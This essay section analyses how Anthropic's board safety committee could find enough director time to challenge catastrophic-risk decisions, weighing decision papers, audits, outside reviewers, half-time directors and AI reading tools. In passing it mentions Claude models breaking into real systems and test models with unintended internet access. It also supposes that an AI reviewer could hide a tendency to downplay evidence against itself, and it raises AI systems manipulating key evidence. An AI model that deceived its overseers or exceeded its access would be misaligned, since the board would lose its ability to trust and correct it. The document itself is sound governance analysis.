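A member of Anthropic's safety committee is about 50 hours a year short of what informed challenge requires. A board can close the gap by cutting the work, giving parts of it to other people, or finding directors with more time. The table shows the effect of each remedy on its own in the central case, where a member needs 146 hours and has 96. All the savings are assumed, and they can't be added together because several remedies save the same reading.

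| Remedy | Term of the formula it changes | Hours needed (H) | H divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 146 | 1.52 |
| Check only the procedure for minor releases | p, b and d for those releases | 141 | 1.46 |
| Fixed-format decision paper | L | 122 | 1.27 |
| Small committee that reports to the board | None for its members | 150 | 1.56 |
| Subjects divided between two members | p and F | 126 | 1.31 |
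| Staff who work for the committee | p, b and F | 132 | 1.38 |
| Directors' own advisers | F | 138 | 1.44 |
| Internal audit | I, and p, b and d for minor releases | 137 | 1.43 |
| Outside review of Risk Reports | p | 137 | 1.43 |
| Half-time directors | A | 146 | 0.18 |
| AI tools that halve reading time | v | 122 | 1.27 |

Only the half-time directorship closes the gap by itself. The others leave most of the meetings, learning and incident work in place.

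### Full review only for the releases that matter

The central case already includes most of this saving, since it allows 8.1 hours for each ceiling-raising release and one hour for each minor one. Treating all 12 releases as ceiling-raising would bring the total to 203 hours. Further reducing the review of the eight minor releases, to a check of the procedure, would save less than six hours.

A committee that reviews only releases can miss a powerful model that the company keeps for itself. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, an internal system it has no plans to release. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on the company's test of whether a model could substitute for its researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. According to The Next Web, Model 2 has not been through the full set of pre-release tests.

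Anthropic's duty to publish a separate risk analysis partly covers this case. The company must publish it within 30 days of concluding that an internal model is significantly riskier than those it has already analysed. A committee could use the same trigger to decide which models to review, whether or not customers ever use them.

### A decision paper in a fixed format

A decision paper states management's claim, the strongest evidence against it and the remaining doubt. Suppose each of the year's seven major releases and Risk Reports comes with a 15-page decision paper. A director spends half an hour reading it and another half hour on sections of the full document that she chooses. Her reading for all seven falls from about 32 hours to seven, and her yearly total falls to 122 hours.

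The February Risk Report shows what such a paper might contain. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, so the risk from automated research was very low. Its main evidence was the survey of 16 staff, and METR later examined how the company had run it. Five of the 16 first gave an answer other than "unlikely", and Anthropic went back to those five to clarify what they meant. The lowest probability anyone could choose was "less than 50%", so even a unanimous result could not have supported a rating of "very low".

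One of the five participants never directly answered the question. Anthropic still wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, and METR pointed out that this counted a missing answer as a no. All of this would fit on half a page under "evidence against" and "remaining doubt", and a director who read it would know what to ask.

If managers who want to launch write the second part, they will be tempted to choose contrary evidence that they can easily answer. Anthropic's board already receives the internal feedback on each Risk Report, so the people who wrote that feedback could draft the second part instead. The company tried something similar in 2025, when an internal stress-testing team and METR each reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Both accepted the overall rating but doubted some of the argument and evidence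 behind it.

A fixed format also leaves out any danger that nobody has made a claim about. The half hour of free reading is partly meant for finding such dangers, though it probably wouldn't be long enough to find one.

### A small committee with divided subjects

A small committee reduces the board's total hours but not those of the committee's own members. If all five of Anthropic's outside directors practised informed challenge, they would need 731 hours between them. With two on the committee and three checking only the procedure, they would need 382. The two members would still have 146 hours of work each, plus an assumed four hours a year to write reports for the others. The other three would mostly know only what the committee members chose to tell them.

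Members can save time by dividing the subjects. Suppose two members each read half of what they would otherwise read in the major system cards and Risk Reports, and halve their technical teaching and outside research. Each also spends half an hour per document hearing about the other's half. Each member's total would then fall to 126 hours, or to 114 if four members shared the work in the same way. Meetings would stay the same length because everyone has to hear the briefing.

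But some dangers don't fit neatly within one member's subject. The gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters came from a setting meant only for internal use. The Next Web reports that the setting switched off blocking and logging on the platforms where contractors rated models. The member responsible for biology would naturally have asked how well the filters worked, and the member responsible for security would have asked who could steal the model. Neither question directly addresses whether the filters were running for contractors.

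Members could swap subjects every year or two, which would give each subject a second reader eventually, at the cost of more learning time.

### Staff and advisers who answer to the directors

One full-time analyst could read all of Anthropic's published documents for the year in less than three working weeks. Suppose the committee employs one, and each member halves her reading on major releases, Risk Reports and serious incidents. She also halves her outside research and her time on follow-up evidence about releases, but spends an hour a month supervising the analyst. Her total is then 132 hours.

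That is a small saving for a full-time salary. The better reason to hire an analyst is that someone who works for the committee would then have read everything. The committee would need to control the analyst's hiring, pay and dismissal. Even then, the analyst would depend on management for documents and might hope to work for management later. A strong analyst could also end up making the committee's decisions, with the directors approving whatever the analyst recommends.

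Many directors already get advice privately. *When Directors Need Direction* (Larcker, Miles and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 79 directors published by Stanford and the Hoover Institution, found that 90% used paid coaches or informal advisers: 86% used informal advisers and 18% used paid coaches. A typical director had three to five informal advisers, and 71% of directors had relied on them for more than ten years.

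If friends with the right expertise halved the 16 hours of technical teaching and outside research, the total would fall to 138 hours. Most directors probably don't have advisers who could do this. In the survey, 72% of directors turned for advice to board members at other companies and 60% to former colleagues, who may know very little about testing AI models.

Larcker and colleagues also warn that a stable circle of advisers can reinforce what a director already believes and can leak confidential matters. A director could ask a friend how a good test for dangerous capabilities works, but she couldn't show the friend an unredacted Risk Report. Delaware protects directors who rely on outside experts only if the experts were selected with reasonable care by the company or on its behalf, which usually excludes a friend. If the committee formally hired an adviser under a duty of confidentiality,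 the director could share the report and could also qualify for that protection.

### Internal audit

Large companies often organise risk management in three lines of defence. Jonas Schuett's *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks From AI* (2022) applies this structure to AI developers. The first line is the teams that build and run the models. The second is risk specialists who advise and challenge those teams. The third is internal audit, which is independent of senior management and tells the board whether the first two lines work.

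In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Schuett argued that internal auditors could give directors a more accurate picture of the company's risk and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. He also acknowledged that audits slow work, that senior management can capture the audit function, and that its value depends on whether the auditors can spot bad practice.

Auditors could check the procedures for minor releases, sort minor incidents, and do most of the work of confirming that repairs are effective after a serious incident. Each director would save 12.6 hours on these tasks and spend 3.2 hours reading and discussing four audit reports, so the director would need 137 hours a year in total.

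Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out its policy, but doesn't say that the reviewers report to the board. It also promises to commission a third-party review, about once a year, of whether it followed its main procedures, but that review doesn't cover whether the outcomes were good. The internal team that the White House Accord calls for could become a true third line if it reported to the board committee and the committee, rather than the chief executive, chose its head.

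Audits are more useful for process oversight than for informed challenge. An auditor can establish that 16 people filled in a survey, but whether their answers are useful evidence about catastrophic risk is a technical question. A director who assumed a clean audit had settled that question would be worse off than one who knew there had been no audit.

### Outside reviewers

Anthropic has published detailed rules for outside review of its Risk Reports. It says it will choose reviewers who have significant experience of dangerous-capability evaluations and incentives to be candid. Their revenue and reputation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not have relatives, partners or housemates at the company.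 Anthropic consults its board on the choice, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve it.

The rules require a review only if both the Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the company's conclusions. The board, the trust, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can each declare on their own judgement that the public version leaves out too much, but the condition about the model depends on the company's own finding.

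The trust can also request a review of all or part of any Risk Report, and the result may be public or private. It did not request one for the August report. A director who wanted a review could ask the trustees to request it.

Williams and Freund criticise the narrow trigger. Anthropic replies that no well-established organisations exist for this work. Williams and Freund answer that the company could encourage people to set up such organisations by committing to work with them.

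If an outside review let a director spend two hours, including the time to read the review, on each Risk Report instead of 5.1, her total would be 137 hours. But reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment, so their comments could arrive 37 days after the directors get it. By then management has already approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the outside review before the board's, and may later require this.

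In practice, one review was about on schedule and another was slower. METR (2026) published its review of the *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 on 12 March, 29 days after the date of the version it assessed. Its review of the five-page section on automated research took 52 days, from 6 March until METR delivered its final text on 27 April. In that time Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and neither the rating nor the review applied to that model.

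METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but mostly for reasons that were not in the report. It relied on its own tests and on the months in which people had used Opus 4.6 without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. Directors deciding in February did not have that record of use. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied only on the report's evidence.

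This pilot was less independent than one might expect from the policy's rules. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the whole review. It removed nothing, but METR wants to limit this power to redactions. METR also did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons, where the contractor gap was still open, so a director could not have relied on its review to cover the full report.

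Outside reviewers have an advantage over committee staff because they can serve several boards at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a single assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. A director at any of the four could use the report to see whether her company was unusual.

### Directors with more time

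A half-time director would leave H unchanged and raise A. If half-time means 1,000 hours a year and other board business still takes 204, she would have 796 hours for catastrophic risk. Informed challenge would use 18% of that, and independent review about half. If releases and document lengths both doubled, independent review would take 789 hours, which would barely fit. A full-time director with 2,000 hours could do today's independent review in 23% of her available time.

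At the rate Anthropic now pays its outside directors, $425,000 for roughly 300 hours, a half-time post would cost about $1.4 million a year. The company could easily afford that, but the pay may be most of the director's income, and the risk of losing it could make her very reluctant to fall out with the executives. A fixed term that management can't cut short would help, as would paying her in cash rather than shares.

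Half-time service would also exclude most people who run another organisation. Anthropic's committee would lose a member like Vas Narasimhan, who knows from his own company how regulators question a product's safety.

A board could compromise by having one member work half-time and chair the committee while the others work fewer hours. The chair would then have time to read everything, but the others would have to be careful not to leave the thinking to her.

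### AI tools for reading

An AI tool can effectively raise v, the reading speed. If it halved the time a director spends on all her reading, including incident reports, her total would be 122 hours.

Anthropic has tried using an AI reviewer. The Next Web reports that the company gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft of the August Risk Report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The model took 24 minutes, while a director would need about eight hours to read the published report once.

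The output was useful. It included criticism of one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports", and of Anthropic for fully redacting an incident that was among the most informative about its models' alignment. It also showed that senior people had argued both for and against raising the risk rating. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair, but didn't rework the report to address them in detail.

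A director has good reason to want that kind of information but equally good reason to distrust its source, because a Claude model checked a report that was partly about whether Claude models might mislead the company. The review disclosed this conflict at the start, but disclosure doesn't remove it. If the model had a hidden tendency to play down evidence against itself, that tendency could also affect the review.

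The company's own tests can't rule that out. After reviewing the incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic also recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers across the industry carefully consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

Using a competitor's model would remove the most direct conflict, but it would require sending confidential papers to a rival. The committee could instead run a model with freely downloadable weights on its own computers. Such a model may be weaker than the company's best, but it is probably good enough to find and compare passages.

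The safest tasks to give the tool are those whose results a director can check against the original text. She could ask for every test result close to a threshold, or every claim that has changed since the last system card, and read those passages herself. A general summary is riskier because she can't see what it leaves out. She should also write the instructions and run the tool herself, since whoever does that decides what the tool looks for.

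### What a combination would achieve

The decision paper and internal audit save different hours, so their savings add up and reduce the total to 112 hours. An AI tool that halved the remaining reading, except for the sections a director chooses to read in full, would reduce the total to about 103.

That is still more than 96 hours but within the upper end of the range for a busy committee member. At 112 hours, she would be 16 hours short, or about 20 minutes a week. Asking her for that extra time looks much easier than finding another remedy and would avoid most of the problems of a half-time directorship.

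### The case against delegation

Nearly all of these remedies require a director to rely on someone else's reading. Supporters point out that she already does, because nobody can absorb 900,000 words a year in 96 hours. METR's specialists took seven weeks to review five pages and the material behind them. A director who did that review herself would do it less well and have no time for anything else.

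The objection is that each layer can filter out exactly what the board most needs to hear. If a piece of bad news has to pass through k people or teams, and each passes it on with probability q, the chance that it reaches the board is:

P = qᵏ

If bad news must pass through four layers to reach the board, and each layer passes it on nine times in ten (an invented figure), the board hears it 66% of the time. A fifth layer would lower this to 59%. Adding a second, separate route with four equally reliable layers would instead raise the chance from 66% to 88%.

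Whether delegation is dangerous therefore depends heavily on how a board arranges it. If an analyst only summarises management's papers, directors get the same information through one more layer. Directors gain a second source of information if the analyst can talk to the testing staff and ask for raw results.

Boeing's 737 MAX is the best-documented case from another industry of a warning that was lost as information moved up the company. The analysts assumed that pilots would respond quickly, and the reassuring safety rating was accurate if they did. Everyone who passed the rating on could have done so honestly without mentioning that assumption. Boeing's safety committee now meets the chief engineer in private, which gives it a second source of information.

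Something similar happened in Anthropic's staff survey, with much lower stakes. The number of uncertain answers fell from five to zero after follow-up conversations and a summary. The system card did report the five, but the missing answer became known only because METR could question Anthropic's staff and see unpublished material.

Separate routes all miss a problem when nobody on any of them thinks to look for it. For example, Mowshowitz notes that models in Anthropic's misconfigured cyber tests had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs, and that the company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search its records. More layers would not have helped, and a second route would have helped only if someone on it had asked a different question.

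The objection is right about layers that management controls, but it is much weaker for people who report directly to the committee. Directors can safely delegate a lot of reading if they keep some direct contact with the staff who run the tests. In the central case, that contact takes about eight hours a year, and these are the worst hours to cut. They include six hours of talks with safety staff and half an hour without management for each major release.

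Anthropic could easily add another route to the board by guaranteeing that any complaint about a Risk Report can go to a director. The policy now guarantees this only for complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer. At least 200 of its employees receive each Risk Report unredacted, and any of them might notice something the board should know.
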